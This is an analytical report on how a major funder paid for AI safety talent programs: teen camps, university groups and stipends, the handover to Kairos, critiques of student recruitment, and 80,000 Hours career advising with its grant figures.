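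The application created some pressure too. It asked students to analyze an essay on AI risk, according to a fellow who later worked for Atlas as a junior counselor. The fellow defended the $50,000 partly because it gave applicants a strong incentive to understand the argument and write a thoughtful counterargument. Asking for a counterargument is much better than asking for agreement, but a teenager who suspects that the judges worry about AI still has a financial reason to soften their criticism. One finalist thought that answers had to fit the staff's way of thinking, and that this favored students from elite schools.

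Atlas was open about AI, but less so about its funder's aims. Its website named Open Philanthropy but described it only as "a large philanthropic organization in the US." Parents would have had to look up the grant to learn that it was meant to bring people into work on catastrophic risks. A sentence on the application form would have told them, and it seems unlikely that many would have withdrawn their children.

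Young participants can also be drawn into public controversy over a funder's spending, which they shouldn't have to defend. The critic's post accused an 18-year-old fellow of improperly holding a second scholarship and linked to the fellow's profile. The forum's moderators removed the links and said the claim was probably misleading.

### What became of the students

Atlas's own evidence is mostly about how students felt. They rated the program 9 out of 10 at the end and again several months later. The typical fellow reported using the reasoning techniques about once a week, compared with once a month before the program. The organizers judged the program fairly transformative for about 30% of fellows. One fellow later helped draft a proposal for an international agency to verify AI agreements, as part of a report for the UN's disaster-risk office.

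None of this shows how many students changed careers. Comparing the fellows with the finalists, who nearly got in, would be more useful, but it is too early to compare their careers because many of the 2022 and 2023 fellows are probably still at university.

In the funder's 2023 survey, 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to do so listed their main career influences. Seven named ESPR and six named Atlas, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, while university groups had 82 mentions. SPARC is not on the published list, where the least-mentioned programs have five mentions each.

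The small counts mean little without knowing how many alumni each program had and how many of them took the survey. Atlas had about 110 students in its first summer, so its six mentions seem high, but some may have come from staff. Aric Floyd, who now presents videos about AI, taught at Atlas, where he met the colleague who later recruited him.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind attended ESPR when he was 17 or 18. He says he picked up ideas about ambition and clear thinking there and got to know people in the community. But he had discovered LessWrong and effective altruism at 14, and after ESPR he still expected to work in finance. The camp seems to have helped him without deciding his career. Such programs are hard to evaluate because the teenagers who apply may already be interested in the ideas, as he was.

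### Whether the funder still pays

A commenter on LessWrong complained that SPARC and FABRIC, which runs ESPR, could no longer get funding from Open Philanthropy. The grant records largely support this. SPARC's final payment was an exit grant, and Open Philanthropy's *FABRIC* (2024) also describes a $582,000 grant for about a year of operations as an exit grant. A third exit grant went to Non-Trivial, which runs an online fellowship for young people interested in research careers, according to Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial* (2025). Open Philanthropy gave no reasons on the grant pages.

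| Program | Known total from Open Philanthropy | Last known grant |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | $1.7 million | Exit grant, August 2024 |
| ESPR and FABRIC | at least $6.3 million | Exit grant, 2024 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $8.8 million | General support, April 2023 |
| Non-Trivial | at least $0.9 million | Exit grant, April 2025, for two years |

SPARC's total includes renewals of $560,000, in Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018), and $700,000, in Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2022).

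Other donors have filled only part of the gap. According to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to FABRIC*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round included $85,000 for FABRIC, about a seventh of the exit grant.

The funder still supports young people through its grant to Non-Trivial, which should last until about April 2027. In March 2026 Bergal listed ESPR among the kinds of events that tend to work, and praised Kairos for taking on workshops for "promising young people," which she considers badly neglected. But she thinks short AI timelines weaken the case for high-school programs, and the retreats on her list of projects she would like to see now were for university students.

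## Paying for university groups

University students are closer to choosing a career than the teenagers at Atlas or ESPR, and a student club costs much less to run than a summer camp. The default grant for a large effective altruism group is $4,500 to $9,000 a year, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Group Support Grants*. Atlas spent more than five times the top of that range on each student in 2023.

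The university groups that Open Philanthropy funded were mostly effective altruism groups, which introduce students to a range of causes, and AI safety groups, which concentrate on AI. Many AI safety groups began inside effective altruism groups and later became independent.

### What a group does in a term

An AI safety group's main activity each term is usually an introductory reading group, which organizers tend to call a fellowship. The AI Safety Student Team at Harvard (AISST) runs one every semester and summer. According to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, participants meet for two hours a week over eight weeks, with lunch or dinner. They read about how companies train language models, how training can produce unwanted behavior, and what researchers know about how neural networks work internally. AISST has typically received more than a hundred applications each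 semester and accepted about half. Applicants need some background in machine learning, and those who prefer policy can take a separate course.

Students who finish either course can apply for membership. Members discuss research and policy proposals every week, can use an office at any hour, and go away for a weekend workshop each semester. AISST also connects them with employers such as Redwood and Anthropic. Nyandoro reported in the student newspaper article *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team* that the group had 35 members from Harvard and MIT about a year after students founded it. It later grew to about 95.

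At Stanford, the AI safety group split off from the effective altruism group in spring 2022. Stanford AI Alignment's *The Tree of Life* describes what led to the split. The organizers did not know many of the students interested in AI alignment, and some who came to the Monday dinners had heard of the introductory course on effective altruism but chose not to apply. Members who became convinced that AI was the most pressing problem often felt they lacked the skills and opportunities to work on it. Others complained that the effective altruism group seemed to be only about AI.

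*AI Safety University Organizing* collects the opinions of organizers from 13 groups. They thought an introductory course should last about seven weeks, though they weren't confident. In a poll at a workshop for organizers, nine agreed and two disagreed that participants should do the reading during the session, since many don't do it properly at home. They also recommended good food, frequent social events, and an application that takes at least 15 minutes, to deter people who would soon drop out.

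The organizers were less sure about advanced technical courses. Programming boot camps take a lot of students' time and need someone who can help debug code. Groups that had tried running their own research projects had mixed success at best. Most organizers preferred to refer members to outside programs that provide research mentors, such as SPAR or MATS, and to spend their own time on work that only a local group can do. A group's value therefore depends partly on whether those programs have room for its members.

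A group also depends on a few students who will soon graduate. Organizers said that finding successors was a significant problem. Open Philanthropy responded to the shortage of good organizers mainly by paying them.

### The University Group Organizer Fellowship

Before mid-2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran the main funding program for university groups. Open Philanthropy then replaced that program with the University Group Organizer Fellowship. EAIF, a smaller fund for effective altruism projects, stopped most of its grants to university groups because it thought Open Philanthropy could give the area more attention.

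In August 2022, Bergal and her colleague Claire Zabel explained the purpose of the new program. Zabel doubted that effective altruism was the best route into work on AI. She thought someone who had just heard a convincing account of the risks would probably try to tell relevant people about them, without first teaching them a philosophy of doing good. The program therefore funded groups on AI safety, forecasting and rationality as well as effective altruism, at any university in the world.

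By then Open Philanthropy had offered money to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated. Bergal wanted people who were open-minded, understood their subject, and were not socially off-putting. She was wary of ambitious organizers with a weak grasp of the ideas, because they could misrepresent those ideas to a larger audience. She relaxed the first two criteria in places far from any existing community, where a better organizer was unlikely to appear soon.

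Open Philanthropy typically paid undergraduate organizers the equivalent of $21 to $27 an hour in the United States and £15 to £19 in Britain. Other part-time organizers in the United States got $25 to $32 an hour. Full-time organizers there started at $5,500 to $7,000 a month, plus $10,000 a year for health insurance. Most grants went to people who worked 15 hours a week or less. Groups could also get money for food, events and other expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year.

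Zabel defended generous pay with a rough calculation. She was fairly confident that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth the money if it made the group five percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than average. She reasoned that an average group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one.

By her numbers, an organizer who works ten hours a week for 30 weeks would cost an extra $4,500 a year. If the higher pay raised the chance of a very strong group by five percentage points, which was only an illustration, Open Philanthropy would spend $90,000 for each additional very strong group, or $180,000 if each group had two such organizers. Whether that is worth paying depends on how many members change careers. Zabel called the higher pay an experiment worth trying for a few years.

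### Whether to pay undergraduates

The experiment with undergraduates lasted a little over two years. In December 2024, Eli Rose of the capacity-building team announced two changes in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024). From the start of 2025, effective altruism groups would have to apply to CEA for money, and new undergraduate applicants to Open Philanthropy would get no stipend, whatever their group's subject. AI safety groups could still claim expenses.

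The evidence on stipends came from surveys of organizers Open Philanthropy had funded. Open Philanthropy found that, on average, stipends made them more motivated, more effective by their own account, and willing to work longer hours. A few could not have organized at all without the money. The team described the effect as substantive but not enormous.

In the same surveys, organizers often said that other students took a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves avoided mentioning the stipends for fear of how it would look. Undergraduates who run other kinds of student club part-time rarely get paid. Rose thought organizers already had enough unconventional ideas to explain, and did not want them to have to defend their pay as well. He called this "spending weirdness points wisely," and said the decision was difficult.

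Open Philanthropy kept paying for groups' expenses because Rose thought retreats and free food did more good, relative to the awkwardness they caused, than stipends did. Graduate students could still get stipends too, and Rose corrected the announcement in January 2025 to say so. Paying graduate students is more normal, and their time is usually worth more.

This was a change of attitude from 2022, when Zabel wrote that the team preferred to explain unconventional choices instead of avoiding them "out of fear of social censure." She also expected good pay to look less odd at an AI safety group than at an effective altruism group, because people associate AI with well-paid technology jobs. The 2024 decision treated both kinds of group the same way.

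Oliver Habryka objected in the comments that Open Philanthropy would waste money by giving up a cost-effective grant to look frugal. He also thought organizers would now have a harder time explaining themselves. They could previously say that paying organizers was worth the cost, but now they would have to add that it looked bad to the students they hoped to teach about cost-effectiveness. In his view, spending more overall to appear thrifty has "at least the hint of deception."

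Another commenter answered that the surveys did not show the stipends were cost-effective. Paid students may do more work than volunteers, but the extra work still has to be worth the money. If paying a group's leaders puts off altruistic students, that is a practical problem, because the group exists to attract them.

How much extra work a stipend buys depends on what the organizer would have done without it. For example, an organizer paid $24 an hour for ten hours a week costs $240. If she would have worked seven hours unpaid, the stipend buys only three extra hours, at $80 each. If she would otherwise have taken a job in a café and done no organizing, it buys all ten hours at $24. If she would have worked ten hours anyway, it buys no extra time, though it might make her stay longer or work harder.

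| Hours she would work unpaid | Extra hours bought | Cost per extra hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $24 |
| 5 | 5 | $48 |
| 7 | 3 | $80 |
| 9 | 1 | $240 |

Open Philanthropy's description of the average effect suggests that most organizers would have done a good part of the work unpaid. For them, the stipend was probably an expensive way to buy time. Habryka's charge of deception seems too strong, since Open Philanthropy published its reason and the unpaid organizers really are unpaid. But he had a point about the evidence, because the surveys recorded how organizers felt and what they thought others felt, not how many good students stayed away from a group because its leaders were paid.

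The objection about money is harder to answer. The only organizer of one group commented on a companion post by the Centre for Effective Altruism (2024) that she was not poor, but without her grant she would have needed a job to cover her living costs. She said the grant was the most important thing that let her start the group, and she feared that only well-off students would be able to run groups. That would also affect who gets hired later, because organizing is a common way to gain experience in the field.

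One reader guessed that few applicants were in real financial difficulty. Another replied that this was the wrong test, since students commonly work for money, and cited surveys in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates had paid jobs, averaging 14.5 hours a week, and 43% of full-time American students worked. A student who already works 14 hours a week is unlikely to add ten hours of unpaid organizing.

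Several commenters suggested a compromise: pay stipends only to students with financial need, at about the wage for an ordinary campus job. This looks better than both the old policy and the new one. It would direct money to the people in the first row of the table, and they could easily explain to classmates that they couldn't afford to do the work for free. But somebody would have to assess students' finances, and Open Philanthropy was trying to reduce the work that small grants create.

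CEA said it might support part-time organizers later, but it lacked the staff to set up a system and acknowledged that stipends had downsides. Its ordinary group grants cannot pay for anyone's time.

### Kairos and the Pathfinder Fellowship

Open Philanthropy gave up the rest of the program on July 22, 2025. Kairos, a nonprofit founded a year earlier, took over funding for most AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy said that its view of student groups had not changed but that organizers had benefited from more active support than it could give.

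Kairos combined the money with its existing mentoring program to create the Pathfinder Fellowship. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) sets out the terms. Each group gets $500 to start with, then more based on a budget that the organizers draft with a mentor's help. Selected graduate students can get stipends, but undergraduates cannot. Experienced organizers who don't want a mentor can apply for money alone at any time of year.

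The mentors have run a university group themselves, usually for at least a year. Kairos asks them to hold three weekly one-hour calls with a new organizer, then to keep in touch less often. Organizers also get workshops, a shared online chat and a library of articles on running a group.

Kairos also changed how the money reaches students. Open Philanthropy paid grants into organizers' personal bank accounts, which could complicate their taxes. Most Pathfinder groups instead get a payment card with a spending limit, through a nonprofit that acts as their legal sponsor. This makes spending easier to track.

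Pathfinder had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries in fall 2025, according to Kairos. By 2026 it supported more than 100 organizers a semester, up from 15 when it began, Kairos (2026) reported when it announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. Part of that growth came from taking over groups that Open Philanthropy already funded, but it happened without undergraduate stipends, so the end of pay did not stop students from organizing. A surge of interest in AI may have hidden some of the harm from ending stipends. Applications to SPAR, which Kairos also runs, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months.

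Kairos' *Head of Groups* (2026), a job advertisement, describes a worldwide network of nearly 100 groups, up from "a few dozen," with $9.5 million in funding over two years. With no new groups, that would average about $47,500 per group per year, above Open Philanthropy's usual range for expenses. Kairos promised in 2025 to keep funding groups at similar levels, so much of the money is probably for expansion. Kairos is considering full-time regional organizers, residencies for the best student leaders, and new groups at strong universities.

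Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, count groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. With money from Kairos, they search online for students who might start one, interview them, and help them prepare for Pathfinder. Kairos previously lacked the staff to look for founders systematically, so a new group depended on a student who already knew about AI safety and the support available.

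Chin and Rodskog say the two main drawbacks of founding a group are the time that organizing takes and the fear of becoming "the AI safety person" on campus with nobody to help. For promising groups, they offer to do some of the organizing themselves or to find volunteers from other universities. This is an alternative to stipends, which were meant to solve the same problem, but outsiders may understand a campus less well than its own students do.

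Pathfinder's achievements are harder to determine. Kairos identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after taking part in one of its programs. It used an AI agent to search for past participants, then checked each result by hand, and considers the count conservative. Kairos believes its programs deserve most of the credit for a large share of these careers, partly because many of the people had encountered no other AI safety program.

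Kairos does not divide the 80 by program, so the figure does not measure Pathfinder's results alone. Kairos once listed on its website more than 800 people supported through SPAR and just over 120 organizers through Pathfinder, so SPAR may account for most of the jobs. The count also leaves out club members who never joined a Kairos program, the people groups mainly exist to help. For example, it would not include a student who took an introductory course at a Pathfinder group and went straight to MATS. Tracking those students would show much more about the value of groups, which were also the most common career influence in the funder's 2023 survey.

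Kairos reports that its most promising participants now start useful work within five to nine months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. For Pathfinder, "most promising" means roughly the top 30%. Kairos attributes the change mostly to a greater sense of urgency, which has led some students to drop out of university. The shorter delay makes student groups more worth funding if AI is advancing fast, but students who leave university early take a personal risk that the estimate doesn't include.

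### Why a large funder gives up small grants

Small grants take a lot of staff time per dollar. If 100 groups each submitted a budget every semester, someone would have to review 400 budgets in two years. Coefficient Giving can instead make one large commitment to Kairos and let Kairos's staff handle the budgets. Rose described university groups as especially demanding to fund well and said that Good Ventures wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that take less effort. He added that it had not decided to leave this area.

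A specialist also learns more about each group. CEA and Kairos mentor organizers and meet them at events, so they can notice when a group is struggling, while Open Philanthropy mostly saw applications. Bergal and Zabel had warned at the start that their team had less staff capacity for the work than CEA and might be slow to provide support. EAIF had left the area because Open Philanthropy had more capacity, and Open Philanthropy left within three years for much the same reason.

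The groups still depend on Coefficient Giving, which supplies the money for the grants it handed over. Kairos also credits the funder's capacity-building team with "substantially shaping the strategy" behind Kairos's expansion. Coefficient Giving still influences the general direction, but it no longer decides whether a particular club gets money for a retreat. It probably also loses some early contact with students who might later become grantees, and that contact was one reason for having a capacity-building team.

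Groups now depend on smaller organizations with less spare capacity. CEA's team for university groups had fewer than three full-time staff when it canceled an organizers' retreat and a summer internship to concentrate on mentoring. In 2025 CEA stopped paying out group grants until August 1, which it expected to affect mainly universities whose terms began around then, including some in Australia, Brazil and India (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2025). Kairos grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 when it announced the $50 million, and one commenter warned that it was expanding in too many directions.

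Relying on specialist funders can also leave some groups without a funder. Open Philanthropy had funded student groups on forecasting and biosecurity, and readers asked in 2024 what would happen to them. CEA believed they could keep applying to Open Philanthropy, like AI safety groups. When the program closed seven months later, Coefficient Giving named new funders only for effective altruism and AI safety groups. Organizations with full-time staff could use its general application form, but a forecasting club run by undergraduates is not in any of these categories.

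## Recruiting students without misleading or pressuring them

As money for campus groups grew in 2022, people began to complain about how those groups recruited, including some who had run groups themselves. In July 2023 the Washington Post reported on the subject, using Stanford as its main example. It described wealthy technology donors, including Open Philanthropy, as recruiting "an army of elite college students" to fight rogue AI.

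The critics allege that groups hide their links to effective altruism, rate students by how useful they might become, steer them toward one conclusion, spend lavishly, make students socially dependent, and bypass academic review. These allegations are separate, so one could be true of a group even if the others are false.

The Post wrote mainly about AI safety groups, but nearly all the detailed complaints from insiders are about effective altruism groups. Those complaints may still be relevant to the AI safety groups that grew out of effective altruism groups, since the newer groups could have kept the same habits.

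### Hiding the link to effective altruism

In 2022, Stanford student Gabriel Mukobi published his plan for Stanford AI Alignment, a group intended partly to reach students "without the direct EA association." That September, he advertised its seminar on student email lists. He wrote that AI could end disease and poverty or cause human extinction, and he offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction. The Post pointed out that he mentioned neither effective altruism nor longtermism.

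The best defense of AI safety recruitment is that students can care about the problem without accepting effective altruism. Mukobi assumed that many students who could do good alignment work would dislike some aspects of effective altruism. *AI Safety University Groups* describes reading groups that attracted many students whom general effective altruism outreach would have missed. In *Announcing Open Phil's University Group Organizer and Century Fellowships*, Bergal and Zabel compare AI safety with global health and farm animal welfare, where many people do valuable work without being committed effective altruists.

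That seems right but incomplete. A climate club doesn't have to list the philosophers its founders have read. But Zabel also gave a less flattering reason for funding other kinds of group, which was that they might "avoid some optics concerns." A student reading an email can't tell whether the organizers left out effective altruism because it was irrelevant or because it might put her off. The omission matters more once the group invites her to retreats and conferences full of effective altruists. Mukobi described the connection in a public post, but few students would have looked for that post before accepting the group's free tea.

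Effective altruism groups face the opposite complaint. In *Should EA Introductions Be More Transparent About the State of Cause Prioritization?*, an organizer at the University of Bath's group describes a "bait and switch" in which newcomers expect a balanced comparison of causes, then find that funding is heavily weighted toward some of them, including AI. By this standard, an AI safety group is more honest, because students know from the start which problem it wants them to work on.

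### Rating students by their usefulness

Mukobi compared his plan to a tree, with a broad pool of students as the soil, a "funnel" that picked out the promising ones as the roots, and a pipeline into jobs as the trunk. Students who finished a reading group, stayed interested and impressed the organizers would become core members. They would get regular individual meetings, invitation-only retreats and help finding work. The main measure of success was how many students changed careers because of the group.

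In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022), Theo Hawking objects to similar methods in effective altruism groups. As a student, Hawking had avoided the local group because its friendliness seemed forced. Hawking describes organizers who read introductory talks from scripts designed to win converts and recorded private conversations in a contact database without asking. One of Hawking's friends said he would "run far" from any group that tried to persuade him with a speech someone else had written.

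Hawking also thinks counting converts leads organizers to pick the wrong people. Hawking imagines two students at their first session. Alice has heard many clever arguments for strange ideas, so she disputes the assumptions. The organizers thank her but don't answer her objections, and they keep building on the same assumptions. Bob arrived at university without much direction and is thrilled to find a purpose and a group of friends. An organizer who needs more committed members will spend time with Bob, although Alice is better at noticing when the group is wrong.

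The most useful reply came from James, who worked for the Global Challenges Project, which runs workshops for students. He thought that organizers did neglect people like Alice, but mostly because they had only a few hours a week and found it easier to talk to people who already agreed. He described most groups as small, somewhat chaotic and not very good at optimizing for anything.

Mukobi's own estimate supports the point about time. He calculated that an organizer working ten hours a week could lead reading groups for 16 students and meet five core members individually, so someone has to choose which five. But Alice loses out whether the cause is a target or a lack of time. A busy schedule also doesn't excuse keeping notes on students without their consent, since asking takes less than a minute.

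### Steering students toward one conclusion

The most detailed account of steering is *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), by a student who had just resigned as president of Columbia's effective altruism group. He recalls flying to San Francisco three months after getting involved, for a conference and then a retreat where almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important problem. He knew too little to argue and had no time to look up counterarguments. He went home convinced, but months later, after rereading critics of the movement, he decided that he had been "duped."

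Meanwhile, he had done something similar to others. In the last week of an introductory course, he asked his five students which problem was most pressing. Two said global health, one said climate change, and two said AI safety, although neither had any background in AI. He urged those last two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three. He now thinks he should have helped the two examine how they had reached their answer.

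This is stronger evidence than most of the complaints because he is describing his own unflattering conduct. His broader claim, that such groups work as "factories" for people worried about extinction, is based on Columbia and on conversations with organizers at other selective American universities. He also suspects he overestimates how much instructors persuade anyone. The students who stay may be the ones who already leaned that way. In that case the group mostly selects people rather than changing their minds, though its members still end up surrounded by others who agree with them.

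One commenter on his post explained that this happens even when nobody intends it, because organizers can easily count new AI safety researchers but not people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. The commenter, who was also very worried about AI, wanted AI safety to become a separate movement so that effective altruism could go back to comparing causes. Another commenter objected that it would be wrong to push people out of effective altruism when its principles had led them to AI.

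Independent AI safety groups have partly made that separation. They don't claim to compare AI with malaria, so they can't be accused of rigging the comparison. But they can still influence students' views on how likely a catastrophe is and which dangers deserve attention. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who helped teach a class on human extinction, told the Post that he had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some were more concerned that AI would destroy humanity. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's work on ethical AI, said that the conversation had been "hijacked."

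Open Philanthropy replied on the EA Forum that nobody treats fear of large rises in sea level as a distraction from the climate harms people already suffer. It argued that biased algorithms and catastrophic failures both come partly from the difficulty of making AI behave as its designers intend. That is a fair answer to Gebru, but it doesn't address whether students in reading groups hear her side.

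### Spending and the disputed figures

Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, wrote that effective altruism groups were paying for weekly restaurant dinners and free retreats. He was answering objections to the spending, some of them from committed members, more often than objections to the ideas. He thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile, but argued that a first-year student who can get wages and free flights for running a longtermist group has little reason to examine longtermism closely. He had met several organizers who weren't convinced by longtermism and pursued the funding anyway.

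One commenter replied to Rosenfeld that the movement's early reluctance to pay for retreats and student groups had made him doubt that people took their ideals seriously. Another, who had hiring experience, said candidates asked why the salary wasn't higher more often than they asked why it was so high. These replies weaken the case for Rosenfeld's worry about appearances but not for his worry about judgment, since a student impressed by the money may be even less inclined to question the people providing it.

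The Post brought the spending to a much larger audience. Open Philanthropy did not deny the figures, but it said they needed context.

| What the Post reported | Open Philanthropy's reply |
|---|---|
| "Nearly half a billion dollars" to develop a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI | This was roughly its total spending on AI over eight years. Under 5% went to student activities such as groups and courses. |
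| "As much as $80,000 a year" for undergraduate leaders | The pay was prorated. A student on a gap year, working full time in an expensive city, might get that much, but most got far less. |
| Up to $100,000 a year for a group's expenses | Nearly all groups had much lower budgets. A typical one spent about $2,800 on food, $1,500 on books, $200 on digital services and $3,000 on a retreat. |

Five percent of half a billion dollars is $25 million, or about $3 million a year. The typical budget totals $7,500, less than a tenth of the maximum in the report. According to Open Philanthropy, the program's page also said part-time organizers received prorated pay. At the top undergraduate rate of $27 an hour, someone who worked 15 hours a week for 30 weeks would earn about $12,000. The Post listed think tanks, prizes and research funding among the uses of the half billion, so it did not claim that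 students got it all, but a reader could easily have gotten that impression.

The reply corrects the claim about the scale of the spending but does not settle the complaint. Student groups receive a small share of the money but influence many careers, and $12,000 is a lot for a student club to pay one person. The former Columbia president called his pay "outrageous" and said it had not made him take the role more seriously.

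### Social dependence

The Post described how grants, travel, leadership roles and shared offices build a "close-knit community." Most students would welcome that, but it becomes a problem if a member thinks she would lose friends or a career by changing her mind. The former president of Columbia's group found that people there and at retreats approved when he said he cared about AI safety. Once he had doubts, they expected him to justify them, though they rarely asked believers for their reasons. But he planned to keep spending time with Columbia's organizers after he resigned.

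Outsiders sometimes call effective altruism a cult. A longtime organizer in Cambridge, England, commented on Hawking's post that, at a student fair, people at a nearby stall had overheard about ten groups of three using the word just after leaving the effective altruism stall. These 30 or so students were only 1% to 1.5% of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed by, although others may have thought the same without being overheard. Acquaintances later told the organizer that the free books, written by prominent members, felt like doctrine, and that membership seemed all or nothing.

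Another commenter saw little reason to listen to a few sarcastic teenagers. The Cambridge organizer replied that many students there become influential, and that even thoughtful ones would hear the remarks. James accepted that the movement could seem like a cult, which he attributed to its heavy focus on outreach and to how seriously its members take their ideas. As a new member, he had argued with people who disagreed and persuaded few of them. He now advises organizers that "it's not your job to make someone an EA."

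The Cambridge organizer had come to prefer groups built around a single problem or project, because people can join them without adopting a new identity. This favors AI safety groups, though they can be demanding too. Mukobi's plan included weekly work sessions at which members would pledge to the group what they would finish. The pledges could help a student who wants to learn but be awkward for one who is losing interest.

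### Bypassing academic review

Edwards has himself received funding from Open Philanthropy, which gave him and Steve Luby, a Stanford professor of medicine, more than $1.5 million to start the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The initiative sponsors a student group. Edwards told the Post that online forums work as a form of peer review in AI safety, because authors revise their posts in response to comments. He liked how readable the writing was, but thought the process lacked the precision of expert review and had created an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out."

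The Post also quoted Mukobi's decision to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors," meaning professors who doubted that alignment was worth working on. It left out that the group would still ask such professors for a few minutes at the start of their classes, and would hold off on targeted outreach only until it had a better reputation. Mukobi also hoped that members would publish at mainstream machine learning conferences, and he wanted to attach the group to an existing Stanford research center. In June 2023 he added that the group had diverged significantly from some of its plans, so his post is better evidence of what he intended than of what the group did.

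Even with the qualifications, the plan was bad for the students. A beginner who has read alignment papers for eight weeks would learn a lot from an AI professor who thinks the papers are wrong. Waiting until the group was well established meant its first members would hear the arguments mostly from people who already accepted them.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study by Shazeda Ahmed and others, gives some support to Edwards's remark. It identifies career advising, web forums, forecasting, prize competitions and research papers as ways that ideas develop and spread in the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem avoided academia's drawbacks but may also have lost some of its strengths. The best reply is that the separation has narrowed. 80,000 Hours notes that AI safety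 research now appears regularly at major conferences such as NeurIPS, where outside experts review it. Edwards said that a postdoctoral fellow would teach a regular computer science class on alignment at Stanford.

### What the testimony can support

These accounts show that some effective altruism groups kept records without asking, ignored criticism or favored students who gave the approved answer, but not how common this was. Most come from a few people at selective universities, and some of Hawking's examples are secondhand. The evidence about AI safety groups is even more limited, mainly one Stanford student's plan and emails and a professor's impressions.

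People who left could say the most about how groups recruit, but hardly anyone asks them. Hawking points out that students who walk out of an introductory talk rarely explain why, and that organizers never meet those who stay away because of a rumor. Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey left out anyone a group had put off for good.

80,000 Hours admits that people who don't get involved are hard to survey. It thinks few people give up on AI safety after one bad impression, and that even a mediocre introduction often makes people curious. But it warns that the most capable students may be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and other good options. Suppose a group brings five students into the field and drives away two who would otherwise have joined later. A survey of people in the field would count the five, but the net gain is three. If the two were much more talented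 than the five, the group might have done more harm than good.

An organizer could easily test some of this by sending half of a mailing list the usual invitation and the other half one that names the group's funder and its links to effective altruism, then comparing how many people come and how many stay. If the numbers were similar, organizers would have no reason to leave the information out.

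### Safeguards

In the first session, an organizer can easily explain who pays for the food, how the group began and what the funder hopes members will do. The Bath organizer wants introductory courses to show how funding is divided among causes. On its application form, Open Philanthropy required groups to promise that organizers would read guidance on members' wellbeing and that anyone running an overnight event would have a code of conduct that covered sexual misconduct and told participants whom to contact. These are sensible protections for students at retreats, but neither requires a group to tell students where its money comes from.

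The funder paid more attention to whether organizers could think critically. Bergal looked for open-minded organizers and preferred a small core of members who had good discussions to constant efforts to attract more people. The funder's preferences in 2022 don't show what happened in the reading groups. The Global Challenges Project told visitors to its homepage that they were right to be skeptical. The former Columbia president would go further by asking newcomers who favor AI safety to explain why, and by running writing courses in which students work out their own priorities.

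Rose announced the end of stipends for new undergraduate organizers, which gave them one less reason to keep quiet about their doubts. Mentors in the program Covarrubias and Topaz introduced could ask how organizers treat skeptics and what they tell students about funding.

Whether students have room to decline depends mostly on the organizers. Hawking suggests that groups avoid anything many people would find creepy if they knew about it, which would rule out secret notes. Organizers should also, Hawking suggests, test new ideas on friends outside the movement first. A commenter said that meetups in Boston lend books instead of giving them away, so that nobody treats them as scripture. Hawking also proposes offering pizza to students who quit an introductory course in return for their opinion of it, which a group that already spends $2,800 a year on food could easily afford.

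## Advising people on which career to choose

80,000 Hours gives free advice to people who are convinced that AI is dangerous but don't know what job to look for, such as students who have finished a reading group. In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, 20% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as an influence on their careers.

The 80,000 Hours website explains how to compare careers, describes the problems the group considers most pressing and reviews particular jobs. The site had 6.6 million visits in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours (2025). The podcast team released 45 interviews that year. In 2025 the group launched a YouTube channel, AI in Context. Its first video, about a scenario called AI 2027, had 5.1 million views within a few months.

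Other staff match people with jobs. The job board lists about 5,000 openings a year, headhunters send employers lists of candidates, and advisers hold about 1,400 calls a year. The whole organization cost about $10.4 million in 2024 and had the equivalent of 37 full-time staff.

### From application to introduction

Anyone can apply for a call, but the advisers choose the applicants they think they can help most and who are most likely to enter the careers the advisers favor. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) reports that in a typical month 225 people applied and 41 got advice. The advisers expected about eight of the 41 to make a major career change within 18 months. By 2024 there were 9,444 applications and 1,317 calls, or about one call for every seven applications.

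In 2017, applicants wrote out their plans and questions before a call of 30 to 60 minutes. The adviser began with whatever was stopping the applicant from choosing between options, then suggested specific jobs, funding sources and people to meet. Some advisees also got follow-up emails or further meetings.

Zac Kenton was a doctoral student in theoretical physics in London who planned to stay in academia. According to 80,000 Hours, he came across effective altruism in its career guide, joined Giving What We Can and decided to switch to AI safety. He was working as a data scientist when he had his advising session. The adviser put him in touch with several AI safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning and which jobs to apply for. He then became a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning at Oxford.

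Kenton had decided to change fields before the call, apparently because of the guide. The adviser gave him contacts and a plan, which he might have found on his own, but more slowly.

### The grants and how much they matter

Open Philanthropy lists 13 grants to 80,000 Hours between 2017 and 2025, worth $39.4 million in total.

| Date | General support | Marketing |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1,125,000 | |
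| February 2018 | $510,000 | |
| February 2019 | $4,795,803 | |
| 2020 | $3,457,284 | |
| 2022 | $1,250,000 | $3,000,000 |
| 2023 | $1,200,000 | $2,492,000 |
| May 2023 | $5,575,238 | |
| October 2023 | $4,250,000 | $2,400,000 |
| October 2024 | $6,600,000 | |
| 2025 | | $2,700,000 |

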